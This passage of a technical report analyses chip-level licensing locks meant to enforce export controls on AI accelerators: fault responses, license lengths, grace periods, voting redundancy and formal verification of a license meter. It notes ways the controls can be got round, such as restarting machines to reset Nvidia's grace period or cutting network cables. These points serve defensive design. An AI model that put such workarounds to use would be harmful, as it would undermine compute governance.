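| Cost of a lost hour, per chip | $3 | Above about $56 |
| Length of the lockout | 3 days | More than about 56 days |

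The length of the lockout is the estimate most likely to be wrong by enough to change the answer. A lockout of eight days, the time Google needed to repair its Chromecasts, would not change it. But if the defect is in the silicon, or a locked chip cannot load new firmware, the lockout is permanent and the owners have to buy new chips. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, or $36,000 to $50,000 each. At $40,000 a chip, replacing the fleet would cost $4 billion, and a 5% chance of that each year gives an expected cost of $200 million a year. At that cost, failing open is the better choice by a factor of ten.

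Even with permanent lockouts, failing closed would again be better if each smuggled chip did more than $100,000 of harm a year. Nobody has a reliable figure for that harm, and whether someone could believe it is that high depends on whether they think the chips might help to train a model that designs weapons or would mostly run shopping assistants. Designers have much more control over how long a lockout lasts, because they can make sure that a locked chip still accepts repairs.

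The cost of a lost hour also depends on who uses the chips. Three dollars is meant as a plausible rent, but an emergency service might lose far more than that when its chips stop. Lockouts hurt owners, while unauthorized use mostly hurts everybody else, so a manufacturer and a government could accept the same probabilities and still disagree about how a chip should respond to a fault.

A reduced mode is worth its complexity only if it separates honest from dishonest use. Suppose failing open would have an expected cost of $20 million from misuse, and failing closed would have the same expected cost from lost honest work. Running the chip at half speed might halve both costs, but the total would still be $20 million. A baseline ruleset that preserved 70% of the value of honest work and allowed 5% of the harm from misuse would cost $6 million in lost work and $1 million in harm. If failing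 open would cost far more than failing closed, or the reverse, even a good reduced mode may cost more than the cheaper of the two.

### A response for each fault

A failed check should never give a chip new permission, but it usually shouldn't cancel permission the chip already has. If a license arrives with an invalid signature, the chip can reject it and keep using its current allowance. A smuggler gains nothing from this, and a saboteur can't stop a chip by sending it bad files. Losing contact with the authorizer doesn't invalidate the current license either. The chip can run until its allowance is gone, and designers can decide separately whether to add a grace period after that.

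Counter errors and clock disagreements are harder to handle because they make the remaining allowance uncertain. If clocks disagree, the chip can go by the fastest one. If the counter shows an impossible value, there may be no reliable value to use instead. A reduced mode fits this case well, provided it doesn't use the faulty counter.

A tamper alarm is the strongest evidence of an attack, though accidents can set one off. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuits separate from the processor that checks the rules, so that nobody could trigger the tamper response remotely. This separation also prevents a bug in that processor's firmware from triggering the response on every chip. The chip could respond by locking itself for inspection rather than destroying itself. Destruction makes more sense where inspectors cannot go, because an attacker there could keep working on a locked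 chip.

| Fault | Can an attacker cause it? | Could it strike many chips together? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter error | Yes, but probably with special equipment and chip by chip | Yes, if the chips share a design and started together | Reduced mode until the authorizer resets the meter |
| Clock disagreement | Yes, by slowing or stopping a clock | Yes, if the permitted difference is too small | Keep running, subtract at the fastest clock's rate and report the disagreement |
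| Unreachable authorizer | Yes, by unplugging a cable | Yes, a whole site or every licensed chip | Keep running on the current allowance, then treat the license as expired |
| Invalid signature | Yes, by altering the file | Yes, after a firmware bug or a mistaken change of keys | Reject the new license, keep the current allowance and report which check failed |
| Expired license | Yes, by not renewing, but this gains nothing if the chip then stops | Yes, if the authorizer stops issuing licenses | Fall back to a baseline ruleset if the chip has one, otherwise fail closed |
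| Tamper alarm | Yes, by interfering with the enclosure | Sometimes, if one disturbance reaches a whole room | Fail closed and lock the chip for inspection, with destruction only where inspectors cannot go |

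## Setting license lengths, grace periods and redundancy

A chip that loses contact with its authorizer can keep running on its remaining allowance, so an outage locks the chip out only if it outlasts that allowance. A longer license gives engineers more time to repair the authorizer or the network, but it also lets a chip run that much longer after the authorizer deliberately refuses to renew its license.

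### One day, seven days or ninety

Suppose owners renew only when a license runs out, and renewal dates are spread evenly across the fleet. Chips will then have anywhere from zero to a full license left at any moment. The table compares three license lengths for chips in constant use.

| License | Approved chips locked by a 3-day outage | Approved chips locked by an 8-day outage | Average time a refused chip keeps running | Longest time |
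|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 7 days | 43% | 100% | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 90 days | 3% | 9% | 45 days | 90 days |

An eight-day outage is realistic, since Google and Intoxalock each needed about that long to recover. A 90-day license, however, lasts long enough to train a large model. Meta's pretraining of Llama 3 405B took 54 days on up to 16,384 accelerators, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). An owner who had just loaded 90-day licenses could finish a run of that length after the authorizer had decided to stop it.

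The invented figures from the previous section give a rough idea of the best length. Approved owners have 100,000 chips and lose $72 a day for each one that is locked. The authorizer refuses 10,000 other chips each year, each of which does harm at a rate of $10,000 a year while it runs. With one three-day outage a year, the combined cost of lockouts and unauthorized use is about $18.1 million for one-day licenses, $5.6 million for seven-day licenses and $12.7 million for 90-day licenses. The cheapest length is

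outage length × √(outages per year × daily cost of locking the approved fleet ÷ daily harm from the refused chips),

provided the result is longer than the outage. Here it is about 15 days, at a cost of $4.2 million. Because of the square root, a large error in the estimated harm makes a fairly small difference. If the harm were ten times as great, the best length would be about five days.

Renewing early works much better than any of these. If a chip can hold four days of allowance and its owner tops it up every day, it always has between three and four days left. A three-day outage then locks no chips, and a chip that is refused renewal keeps running for 3.5 days on average. The yearly cost falls to just under $1 million. A nine-day allowance topped up daily would survive an eight-day outage, at a yearly cost of $2.3 million.

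Daily renewal uses up more licenses. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip with 100 spare fuses would run out in 100 days, so it would need fewer, longer licenses.

Long licenses can also delay the use of replacement chips if the authorizer limits how many licenses an owner can hold. Nvidia sells software that divides an accelerator among several virtual machines, each of which borrows a license from a server. If a machine shuts down improperly, its license stays checked out for seven days, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software v19.0 through 19.3* (2025), and a customer who creates and discards machines quickly can exhaust the server's supply. Similarly, if an authorizer allowed one license per approved accelerator, the replacement for a broken accelerator might have to wait until the old license expired, which could take 90 days.

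### Spreading out the expiry dates

Suppose that when an outage begins, the chips' remaining time is spread evenly between a minimum *R* and a maximum *L*. An outage of length *D* then locks

(*D* − *R*) ÷ (*L* − *R*)

of the fleet. An outage shorter than *R* locks no chips, and one longer than *L* locks them all. If the chips have between two and seven days left, a three-day outage locks (3 − 2) ÷ (7 − 2), or 20%, which is 2,000 chips in a fleet of 10,000.

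If every license expires at the same time, the outage locks either the whole fleet or none of it. The licenses could have anywhere from two to seven days left when the outage starts, so there is a 20% chance that all 10,000 chips lock and an 80% chance that none do. The average number locked is the same 2,000.

Whether staggering helps therefore depends on what the chips are doing. A cloud provider with thousands of small customers would rather lose a fifth of its chips than take a 20% risk of losing them all. But a training job that needs all 10,000 chips stops if any one of them stops, so staggering turns a 20% risk of stopping into a certainty. Licenses for chips working on the same job should expire together, and different jobs and sites should have different expiry dates. An operator could arrange this by renewing the licenses for all of a job's chips just before the job starts.

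The total loss also rises faster than the length of the outage, because a longer outage locks more chips and keeps the early ones locked for longer. The average chip loses (*D* − *R*)<sup>2</sup> ÷ 2(*L* − *R*) days in an outage no longer than *L*. With the same spread of two to seven days, the average chip loses 0.1 days in a three-day outage and 1.6 days, or 16 times as much, in a six-day outage.

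### Grace periods and restarts

A seven-day license with a three-day grace period lets a chip that is denied renewal run for ten days, just as a ten-day license would. The grace period is useful only if the chip warns its owner when the period begins. Otherwise, owners will renew on the tenth day.

Nvidia's software for virtual machines has a grace period that gets stricter in stages. A machine without a license starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, the software limits it to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software v16.0 through 16.14*. After 24 hours, the limit drops to three frames per second and CUDA stops. An honest customer therefore sees a problem well before losing all use of the machine. The license lasts one day by default, according to the IT blogger terenceluk (2021).

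But the software starts counting when the machine boots, so restarting the machine every 20 minutes would apparently restore full speed. That may be tolerable when the worst outcome is some lost revenue, but a smuggler with 10,000 accelerators would automate the restarts.

An attacker gains nothing by restarting a chip with Petrie's security blocks, which start with no allowance and stay shut until a new license arrives. But if the designer added a grace period at each start, anyone who could restart the chip could keep using it indefinitely without a license. The designer could instead allow, say, 20 one-day grace periods over the chip's life and record each one by blowing an antifuse in every block. An honest owner could then restart 20 times while the authorizer was unreachable, and a smuggler would gain at most 20 days of unlicensed use. Only some of Petrie's block types have antifuses,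 so the designer would need to add them to the others.

Another solution is to put part of the authorizer inside the data center. Nvidia's *License System User Guide* explains how customers can already run a license server on their own premises with no connection to the company. Since version 3.4, the license files loaded onto these servers have been valid for three years, which would be far too long for export control. A governance version could be a sealed machine that can sign licenses for one site's chips for up to nine days before it needs a refill from the authorizer. The chips could then restart after a storm that had cut both the power and the network. Someone who stole the machine along with the chips would get nine days of use, unless they extracted its signing key. To limit the damage if they did, the key should work only on that site's chips.

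A single local server could fail, so Nvidia lets customers link as many as nine, with a backup taking over when the main one stops. It warns that if one of a pair fails, the other becomes a single point of failure until someone repairs the first. If each of two servers fails twice a year, independently of the other, and repairs take a day, both will be down at once about every 46 years. But if repairs take two weeks, this will happen about every three years.

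### Ten thousand blocks on every chip

A chip with Petrie's embedded off-switch could have 10,000 security blocks, and any one of them could spoil the computation by halting wrongly. In a fleet of a million chips, that makes ten billion blocks. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a false lockout in a year, about ten chips a year will be affected. At one in a million, the number is about 10,000, or 1% of the fleet. (The example near the beginning used one in a million per day, which is 365 times worse.)

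False lockouts disrupt a large training job more than these averages suggest, because one bad chip can stop all the others. A job on 100,000 chips depends on a billion blocks. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing per year, the job would be interrupted 1,000 times a year, or nearly three times a day.

Ordinary parts already cause many more interruptions than that. If each network link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a link failure about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate, less than half an hour. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates one failure from any cause every 18 minutes, based on Meta's experience. The table scales four published rates to a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

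| Published rate | Interruptions a day at 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|
| One every 18 minutes at 100,000 accelerators (Salpekar and colleagues) | 80 |
| 17 in 55 days on 504 accelerators (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 61 |
| 419 in 54 days on up to 16,384 accelerators, for Llama 3 (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 47 |
| 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 accelerators (Salpekar and colleagues), assuming eight accelerators per server | 29 |

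The highest and lowest rates both come from Meta, so it is hard to say how quickly failures increase as clusters grow. At these rates, 2.7 false lockouts a day would add 3% to 10% to the number of interruptions.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how long each interruption lasts. With conventional training, the whole job stops, replaces the bad machine and restarts from its last saved state, which takes up to ten minutes at this scale. At one failure every 18 minutes, that leaves about 10.7 hours of useful training a day, and the false lockouts would take another 27 minutes, or 4% of the useful time. Salpekar and colleagues describe a method that cuts the delay to three minutes by restarting only the affected part of the cluster. The false lockouts would then take about 0.7% of useful time. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a 1–2% rise in cost would be a significant burden in typical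 cases, or 5% if regulations required the feature. A false lockout rate of one in a million could therefore be too high for conventional training without a legal mandate, while one in a billion would hardly matter.

These estimates assume that the operator can quickly find the chip that has locked. But when a block that controls an adder locks, the chip might keep running and produce wrong numbers. In Meta's job on 32,000 accelerators, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days. A block should therefore raise an error whenever it locks, so that operators don't have to search for the chip.

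### Voting on whether to stop

Oil platforms and chemical plants have safety systems that shut down a process when sensors detect danger. Engineers call a shutdown with no danger present a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that IEC 61508, an international standard for such systems, treats a spurious trip as a "safe failure", even though an airbag that inflates while someone is driving is not safe. IEC 61511, a related standard, requires designers to estimate the spurious trip rate, and a specification for a governance feature could sensibly require the same for false lockouts.

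Safety engineers reduce spurious trips by installing several channels, each a complete copy of the check, and combining their outputs by vote. One-of-two voting stops the process if either channel trips, while two-of-two voting stops it only if both do.

To estimate false lockouts under each arrangement, let λ be the number of times a year that one channel wrongly calls for a stop, and τ the time in years that it takes to repair the channel. If the channels fail independently and rarely, the approximate rates are as follows:

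- With one channel, every error stops the chip, so the rate is λ.
- With one-of-two voting, an error in either channel stops the chip, so the rate is 2λ.
- With two-of-two voting, one of the channels errs 2λ times a year. The chip stops only if the other one also errs before the repair, which has a probability of about λτ. Multiplying the two gives 2λ<sup>2</sup>τ.
- With two-of-three voting, the first error occurs 3λ times a year, and either of the two remaining channels can supply the second vote, with a probability of about 2λτ. The rate is 6λ<sup>2</sup>τ.

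Suppose a fleet has 10,000 chips, each channel errs once in 100 years, and a repair takes a week. Suppose also that each channel has a 1% chance of failing to stop an unlicensed chip. The fourth column shows the case where 10% of each channel's errors have a cause that affects all the channels at once.

| Voting | Rate of false lockouts | False lockouts a year, independent errors | False lockouts a year, 10% shared errors | Chance of a missed lockout, independent errors |
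|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | λ | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| One of two | 2λ | 200 | 190 | 0.01% |
| Two of two | 2λ<sup>2</sup>τ | 0.04 | 10 | 2% |
| Two of three | 6λ<sup>2</sup>τ | 0.12 | 10 | 0.03% |

Two-of-three voting is the only arrangement here that greatly reduces both kinds of failure. But it depends on someone noticing the first faulty channel, which is easy to miss because the other two outvote it. If faults go unreported and unrepaired, about 69 of the 10,000 chips will have lost a second channel after five years, compared with fewer than one if repairs take a week. An operator can't replace a circuit inside a chip, so a repair would mean resetting the channel or swapping the whole accelerator.

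*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* reports that formulas of this kind have had weaknesses. They are better for comparing designs than for predicting an exact number of failures.

### Bugs that every channel shares

Engineers usually represent shared errors with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that have a common cause. Lundteigen and Rausand split the rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. The rate for two-of-three voting becomes

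6[(1 − β)λ]<sup>2</sup>τ + βλ.

In the example, independent errors contribute 0.09 false lockouts a year and shared errors contribute 10. Adding more channels would not reduce the 10.

For equipment on oil and gas installations, β may be higher than engineers had assumed. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and suggested values of 11% to 20%, depending on equipment type, where an earlier handbook had used 5% to 7%. Those failures would have stopped a safety system from acting, so they correspond to missed lockouts. β could be different for spurious trips. As Lundteigen and Rausand explain, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but won't make it close too early.

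Neither range is a good guide to software bugs. If three channels run the same firmware and all misread a valid license, all three will vote to stop the chip. For a bug like this, β is 1, so the first term of the formula is zero and the rate is λ, the same as with a single channel. Running different firmware on each channel doesn't help if they all receive the same bad input. Three flame detectors from different makers may all react to the same welder's torch, and three license checkers will all reject a file that the network has corrupted.

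The formula also gives only an average. An average of ten false lockouts a year in a fleet of 10,000 could mean that ten chips lock separately each year, or that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of all 10,000 stopping together, as HPE's drives could have done. Spare chips help only in the first case, so a specification should set separate limits for individual and fleet-wide lockouts.

### Processors from three makers

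Petrie and Aarne propose a form of voting for their guarantee processor, which checks whether an accelerator follows agreed rules. A chip could have guarantee processors from several manufacturers, all running the same instructions, and compare their outputs. Three processors could vote on what to do. The main purpose is to prevent a manufacturer from hiding a backdoor, though they compare the method to one engineers use to tolerate faults in safety equipment.

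This would protect owners against a random hardware fault or a design error in one maker's processor, but not against a mistake in the rules or the license software, because all three processors would run the same instructions. To catch those mistakes, separate teams would also have to write their own versions of the software, and they could still make the same error if they worked from the same faulty specification. Their programs might also disagree for harmless reasons, such as rounding a time differently, so the chip would have to tolerate small differences.

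Petrie and Aarne worry that using several makers could make it easier to sabotage a chip with one compromised processor. The risk depends on how many processors must approve before the chip runs. If all three must approve, any one of them can stop the chip, so a saboteur needs to compromise only one of the three makers. Suppose each maker has an independent 1% chance in a given year of shipping a compromised processor. The chance that at least one could stop the chips is then about 3%. If stopping the chips takes two votes, two makers would have to be compromised, and the chance falls to about 0.03%. Two-of-three voting therefore removes most of the risk, as long as a compromised processor cannot also disrupt the wiring or power supply it shares with the others.

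The circuit that counts the votes can fail as well. In the earlier example, a vote-counting circuit that failed at a hundredth of the rate of a single channel would still lock about one chip a year, several times as many as independent errors in the three channels would. The circuit would also give an attacker a single target, which Petrie tries to avoid by scattering thousands of security blocks across the chip.

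A designer could avoid this by voting separately at each of those places, with three blocks of different types guarding each operation and permitting it if any two had allowance left. Without voting, if a chip used four of Petrie's block types and each type had a 1% chance of containing a serious defect, the chance that at least one would stop the chip would be 3.9%.

Using three blocks at each place instead of one would greatly reduce false lockouts for honest owners. Suppose again that each block has a one-in-a-million chance per year of halting wrongly, and that nobody ever repairs one. In a fleet of a million chips with 10,000 such places each, the change would cut false lockouts over five years from about 50,000 to about one, not counting faults in the vote-counting circuits or defects that the types share. The blocks would contain 1.2 billion transistors per chip, or 1.5% of the number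 in an H100, up from 0.5% with single blocks. Security would be somewhat weaker, since an attacker would have to defeat only two of the three types at each place.

Voting can protect the authorizer in the same way. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each license, or perhaps two-thirds of them, to make a stolen key less useful. If there are three regulators, each able to sign 99% of the time, and their outages are independent, requiring all three signatures makes renewals unavailable for almost 11 days a year. Requiring any two cuts that to less than three hours, and a thief still needs two keys. Under the two-signature rule, no single government could lock a rival's chips by refusing to sign, though two could do it together. If the regulators all used the same signing software, one bug could still stop all three.

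## Proving the lockout logic before manufacture

Voting and spare chips don't help when every copy of a license check contains the same mistake, so engineers have to find design errors before manufacture. Petrie expects chipmakers' usual techniques to reduce the risk from flawed security blocks. The main ones are simulation, which runs a description of the circuit on test inputs, and formal verification, which tries to prove that the circuit meets a written requirement.

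Both can work on a license check, but engineers first need to specify exactly when the lock should stop the chip. A bug may also depend on a total that builds up over years. *Bomberman*, a paper on sabotaged chip designs, describes a hidden counter that moves closer to triggering an attack the longer the chip runs. A license meter already has a counter and a circuit that stops the chip, so a designer could accidentally build one that wrongly stops the chip after years of use.

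### Five requirements for a lock

Engineers can write the requirements in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with operators for time. In the table, G means "at every moment" and F means "at some later moment". The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". *Granted* is the total work permitted by all valid licenses that have reached the chip, and *used* is the total work it has done.

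| Requirement | In words | In temporal logic | Would a chip that never runs pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overuse | The chip does no work beyond its allowance | G(used ≤ granted) | Yes |
| No false halt | A chip given a valid license in time never halts | G(used < granted ∧ ¬tampered → runs) | No |
| Recovery | From every locked state except confirmed tampering, a valid license restores operation | G(locked ∧ ¬tampered ∧ valid license → F runs) | No |
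| No outside lockout | No input from an unauthorized party can cause a lockout | G(A runs → B runs) | Yes |
| Limited spread | One fault affects no more than a stated share of chips | G(one fault → locked chips ≤ share × fleet) | No |

*Granted* has to include every valid license that arrived, even if the chip rejected it. Otherwise, a chip that rejected every valid license would have no allowance, and its shutdown would count as correct. *In time* has to mean early enough for the chip to finish checking the signature. *Tampered* has to mean that somebody actually interfered with the chip, because a sensor can misfire.

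The recovery formula would hold even if a chip took a thousand years to restart, so engineers should give F a time limit, such as one minute. Petrie's main security blocks could meet this requirement only if they still generated and sent out a nonce while locked, since a license has to match one. His blocks that count licenses in antifuses would fail it if they stopped accepting licenses after using their 2,000 bits. The designer would have to add the condition "fewer than 2,000 licenses", which would also document the chip's lifetime limit.

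To check whether an outsider could lock the chip, engineers compare two copies of its design, A and B. Both receive the same licenses, and B also receives any other messages an outsider might send. If A runs, B must run too. One of Petrie's alternative blocks waits a second whenever it checks a license, to slow down an attacker's guesses. Anyone who could send that block a junk license every second might keep a valid one waiting until the allowance ran out. The comparison would expose this problem, but it would not cover an outsider who cuts the network cable, because then the valid license never arrives.

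Nobody can prove by examining a single chip that a false lockout would stay confined to part of the fleet, because a design mistake affects every chip that contains it. Engineers have to limit the spread by varying block designs, keys and renewal dates across the fleet. They could still prove narrower claims, for example that losing one signing key cannot lock chips from another batch.

### How a review can approve a chip that never runs

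A chip that never runs cannot exceed its allowance, because *used* stays at zero, and outsiders cannot lock it, because it is already locked. A security review that looks only for bypasses could therefore approve a feature that locks out every owner. Conversely, a chip with no lock at all would pass a check that looks only for false halts. Engineers need to prove the requirements together, on the same version of the design.

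Security projects don't always make availability a goal. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in three open-source roots of trust, the components that verify a system's software when it starts. One of them, Caliptra, is for data center chips. The researchers gave the agents each project's own description of the threats and added the objective that the root of trust should remain available. This matters because bugs can threaten availability, as an earlier one in Caliptra did. Its firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had permission, which could let an unprivileged sender disrupt the service.

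Maintainers of the three projects confirmed 64 of the agents' findings as new security-relevant bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime firmware. The agents also examined hardware designs, where no update can correct a mistake after manufacture. But a review of this kind does not prove that a design is free of bugs. The best AI model that MacDonald and colleagues tested found 17 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra.

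Reviewers can also overlook a mistake in a single line. In an experiment in *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026), a script planted small errors in cryptographic hardware, such as a reversed comparison, and kept only those that passed the functional tests but failed a security check. When the researchers pointed AI reviewers to the faulty part, the reviewers found the error in all 20 sessions on a signature verifier, but in only 3 of 20 on the circuit that guards the keys.

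Generating the requirements automatically may not fix the omission. *ATLAS* (2026), tested on chip designs containing security bugs, uses a language model to turn threats and known types of weakness into formal requirements, then checks them with a commercial proof tool. Such a system would probably include a "no false halt" requirement only if somebody had listed false lockouts among the threats.

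### An overflow after 144 licenses

A made-up license meter shows how a proof can find a bug that ordinary tests miss. It works like this:

1. Two signed 48-bit registers hold *granted* and *used*, in units of 1,024 clock cycles. Both start at zero in the factory and keep their values when the power is off.
2. A valid license adds 976,562,500,000 units to *granted*. That is 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, the size of the example license in Petrie's firmware design, and lasts 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz.
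3. To prevent stockpiling, the meter postpones a new license while more than one license's worth of allowance remains.
4. Each unit of work adds one to *used*.
5. The chip runs whenever *used* is less than *granted*.

A signed 48-bit register can hold values up to 140,737,488,355,327. After 144 licenses, *granted* is 140,625,000,000,000, which still fits. License 145 pushes *granted* past the limit, and it wraps around to −139,873,414,210,656. *Used* is now far greater than *granted*, so the chip stops, even if its owner renewed a day early. Chips that had run continuously since the same date would all stop after about 2.7 years, much as HPE's drives would have failed at 32,768 hours. Another license would close less than 0.4% of the gap between *used* and *granted*, so the meter also fails the recovery requirement.

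A simulation that starts with both registers at zero has no realistic chance of finding this bug, because using up 144 licenses would take about 4,600 years at a million clock cycles per second. An engineer could set *granted* just below its limit and see the bug almost immediately, but would have to think to test that limit first.

Bounded model checking is much more thorough over a short period. It copies the circuit's logic once for each of a fixed number of cycles, joins the copies, and uses a solver to check whether any possible inputs could break the requirement. A check of 100 cycles would cover every possible sequence of licenses and work in those cycles. But it would miss the overflow, because rule 3 prevents anyone from loading 145 licenses in a row. The chip first has to use up at least 143 of them, which takes 1.43 × 10<sup>17</sup> cycles. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*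 (2026) explains that a bounded check that finds nothing supports no conclusion about later cycles. *Property Checking Without Inductive Invariants* (2016) says that methods that could in principle give a complete answer can struggle with such bugs too, because they search every short sequence of events before longer ones.

Induction avoids the long search. For this proof, engineers add an exact count of the *remaining* allowance to the model, but not to the chip itself. They want to prove a statement P, "if *remaining* is above zero, the chip runs". A common version, *k*-induction, has two parts:

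- **Base case:** P is true in the first *k* states after the factory reset.
- **Inductive step:** if P is true in any *k* states in a row, it is also true in the next state.

If both the base case and the inductive step hold, P is always true. *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017) sets out the procedure. A failure in the base case is a real bug, but if the inductive step fails, the tool should try a larger *k*. The procedure can also stop early if the search has covered every reachable state.

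The inductive step can start from any register values, so it can examine license 145 without working through the first 144. This also produces false alarms, because the solver may start from a state that no real chip could reach, as *Generative AI Augmented Induction-based Formal Verification* (2024) explains. For this meter, it might start with *granted* at 1, *used* at 0 and *remaining* at 2. After one unit of use, the chip stops even though *remaining* is still 1. Increasing *k* doesn't help, because the solver can start with the same mismatch more units before the stop.

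The engineer can exclude this false alarm by adding an invariant, a helper statement that *remaining* equals *granted* minus *used*, in arithmetic that wraps at 48 bits, and lies between zero and two licenses' worth. The solver can no longer start with a mismatch, but it might start with 144 licenses granted and one unit left. Loading license 145 then triggers the real bug, in which *granted* becomes negative and the chip stops with 976,562,500,001 units remaining. A bounded check would also find this bug in a single cycle if the engineer let it start from any values that fit the invariant instead of from zero.

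An engineer could still dismiss this result as another false alarm, believing that *granted* will never get that large. If the engineer enters this belief into the tool as another invariant, the tool has to prove it, and the proof fails. If the engineer enters it as an assumption, the tool accepts it without proof and reports success, and the bug goes into the chip.

The correction changes one line. The faulty version compares the two totals:

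```
runs = (used < granted)
```

The corrected version subtracts them first and keeps the result as a signed 48-bit number:

```
runs = (granted - used) > 0
```

With *granted* at −139,873,414,210,656 and *used* at 140,624,999,999,999, the subtraction also wraps around and gives 976,562,500,001, the true allowance. The result must stay 48 bits wide, because if a design tool widened it to 49 bits, it would be negative and the bug would return.

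The inductive step now succeeds. Suppose the invariant is true at some moment. There are three kinds of change to consider:

- **A new license:** the meter accepts it only if no more than one license's worth remains, so the new allowance is at most two. That is about 1.95 × 10<sup>12</sup> units, far below the 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> that fit in the register.
- **A unit of work:** this happens only when *remaining* is at least 1, so it cannot fall below zero.
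- **Both in the same cycle:** the two changes add together and stay within the same limits.

The invariant is true at the start, when everything is zero, so it is always true. The chip therefore runs exactly when some allowance remains, which proves both "no overuse" and "no false halt" for this meter.

Using 64-bit registers with the original comparison would also be safe in practice, because they would take about 176,000 years to overflow. The inductive step would still fail, since the solver could start just below the new limit. The engineer would have to assume a maximum age for the chip, but that assumption would be harmless.

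### What engineers have proved so far

The hardware proof most relevant to a license check covers CHERIoT-Ibex, a small open-source Microsoft processor that attaches permissions to each memory address. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) proved that the processor reads and writes memory exactly as its official specification requires, with some listed exceptions. They also proved that it never gets permanently stuck, provided that memory responds within a fixed number of cycles. Most of the proofs used *k*-induction, and the researchers found nearly all their invariants by examining failed proof attempts, as in the meter example.

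The work revealed about 30 bugs, nearly all in the new memory protection. One was an overflow in the check on every memory access, which subtracted the size of the access from the upper limit of the permitted range. If the limit was 0 and the size was 4, the result wrapped around to 2<sup>32</sup> − 4, and the processor allowed access outside the range. A license meter with the same mistake would cause missed lockouts. The developer and the verification team worked closely together and needed several attempts to fix the bug.

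Ploix and colleagues concede that intensive simulation would have found some of these bugs, because the design was still at an early stage. But they also checked the original Ibex processor, which had already been extensively tested, and found a bug in its memory protection.

CHERIoT-Ibex is small, which made it practical to prove properties for executions of any length. An earlier project on much larger Arm processors achieved only bounded proofs, which cover a limited number of clock cycles. A security block is also small, so current tools should be able to verify the counter and the rules around it.

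Most of the block's transistors check signatures, though, and that part is harder to verify. A signature check consists largely of arithmetic on very long numbers, and Ploix and colleagues did not attempt complete proofs for the processor's multiplication and division instructions. An error in the signature arithmetic might reject only one valid signature in a billion. At two billion licenses a day, the rate Petrie uses in one calculation, about two blocks a day would wrongly refuse a license. A new nonce would probably fix this, if the block could still request one.

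Security firmware also has formal proofs, but many of them cover much less. Petrie and Aarne say that the security logic on Nvidia's built-in microcontrollers "appears to be formally verified". They cite AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language that supports such proofs. According to AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era*, Nvidia proves that its most critical components are free of run-time errors, such as overflows, and that its root-of-trust software also conforms to its specification. Bristol, who works in AdaCore's marketing department, writes that Nvidia uses SPARK only for selected firmware components. A license check would need its own proof, even if Nvidia added it to a component that already had one.

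Proving that firmware has no run-time errors is still useful. *Safe and Secure Software Using SPARK* (2017) shows a program that multiplies a duration by ten and then checks whether the result is in range. The multiplication can overflow before the check, an error that "escaped lots of testing". SPARK treats signed overflow as a run-time error, so an attempted proof would also fail on a firmware version of the faulty license meter and expose its bug. However, a successful proof would not show that the firmware accepts valid licenses, because firmware that rejects them all can also be free of run-time errors.

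*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes how AI coding agents wrote a collection of security software in SPARK. One encryption scheme took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer working without the agents. The paper puts the saving at 20 to 40 times. However, the proofs for the newer encryption schemes and all the communication software show only that the programs are free of run-time errors, not that they compute the right result.

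A full proof of correctness can be much larger than the program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, about 32,000 of 42,000 lines are proof and 6,000 are the compiler. Repeating the verification of seL4, an operating system kernel, took about a person-year after one feature was added. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing their guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, so one such change could add 2.5% to 10% to the design effort.

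Engineers guided both proofs largely by hand. A model checker would automate more of the proof for a small license meter, but someone would still have to find the invariants. Ploix and colleagues made their proofs run fast so that engineers could repeat them after each change. Fast proofs would also help with a license check, because a late change to the file format could invalidate an earlier proof.

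### What a proof leaves out

A proof can show that a chip follows its rule even when the rule is wrong. Petrie's firmware design, for example, requires the chip to accept only rising license IDs. Firmware that rejects an honest owner's license 7 because license 8 arrived first meets that requirement. Ploix and colleagues were able to use an official specification, but nobody has published one for an operating license. People who run data centers should help write it, since they know how replacements, restarts and late renewals happen in practice.

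Proofs can also succeed for trivial reasons. Suppose an engineer mistakenly tells the tool that no valid license ever arrives. "No false halt" then passes, because the chip never has any allowance to lose. To catch this mistake, engineers can have the tool find an example in which the chip loads a license, uses it up and renews it. They can also break something on purpose and check that the proof fails. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* describes a check of this kind, done by removing one term.

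Assumptions about clocks and resets need separate evidence. The proof of the license meter assumes that *granted* changes instantly, but in a real chip the power could fail after the memory has saved only half of the new total, leaving a mixture of old and new digits. A proof of recovery would have to assume that another processor on the chip delivers the license within a fixed time. That processor could hang, as the NVLink firmware on Nvidia's B200 did after about two months.

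The proof should cover the exact configuration that goes on sale. The CHERIoT-Ibex proof excluded debug mode and an optional set of instructions, and another team later found a bug affecting some of those instructions.

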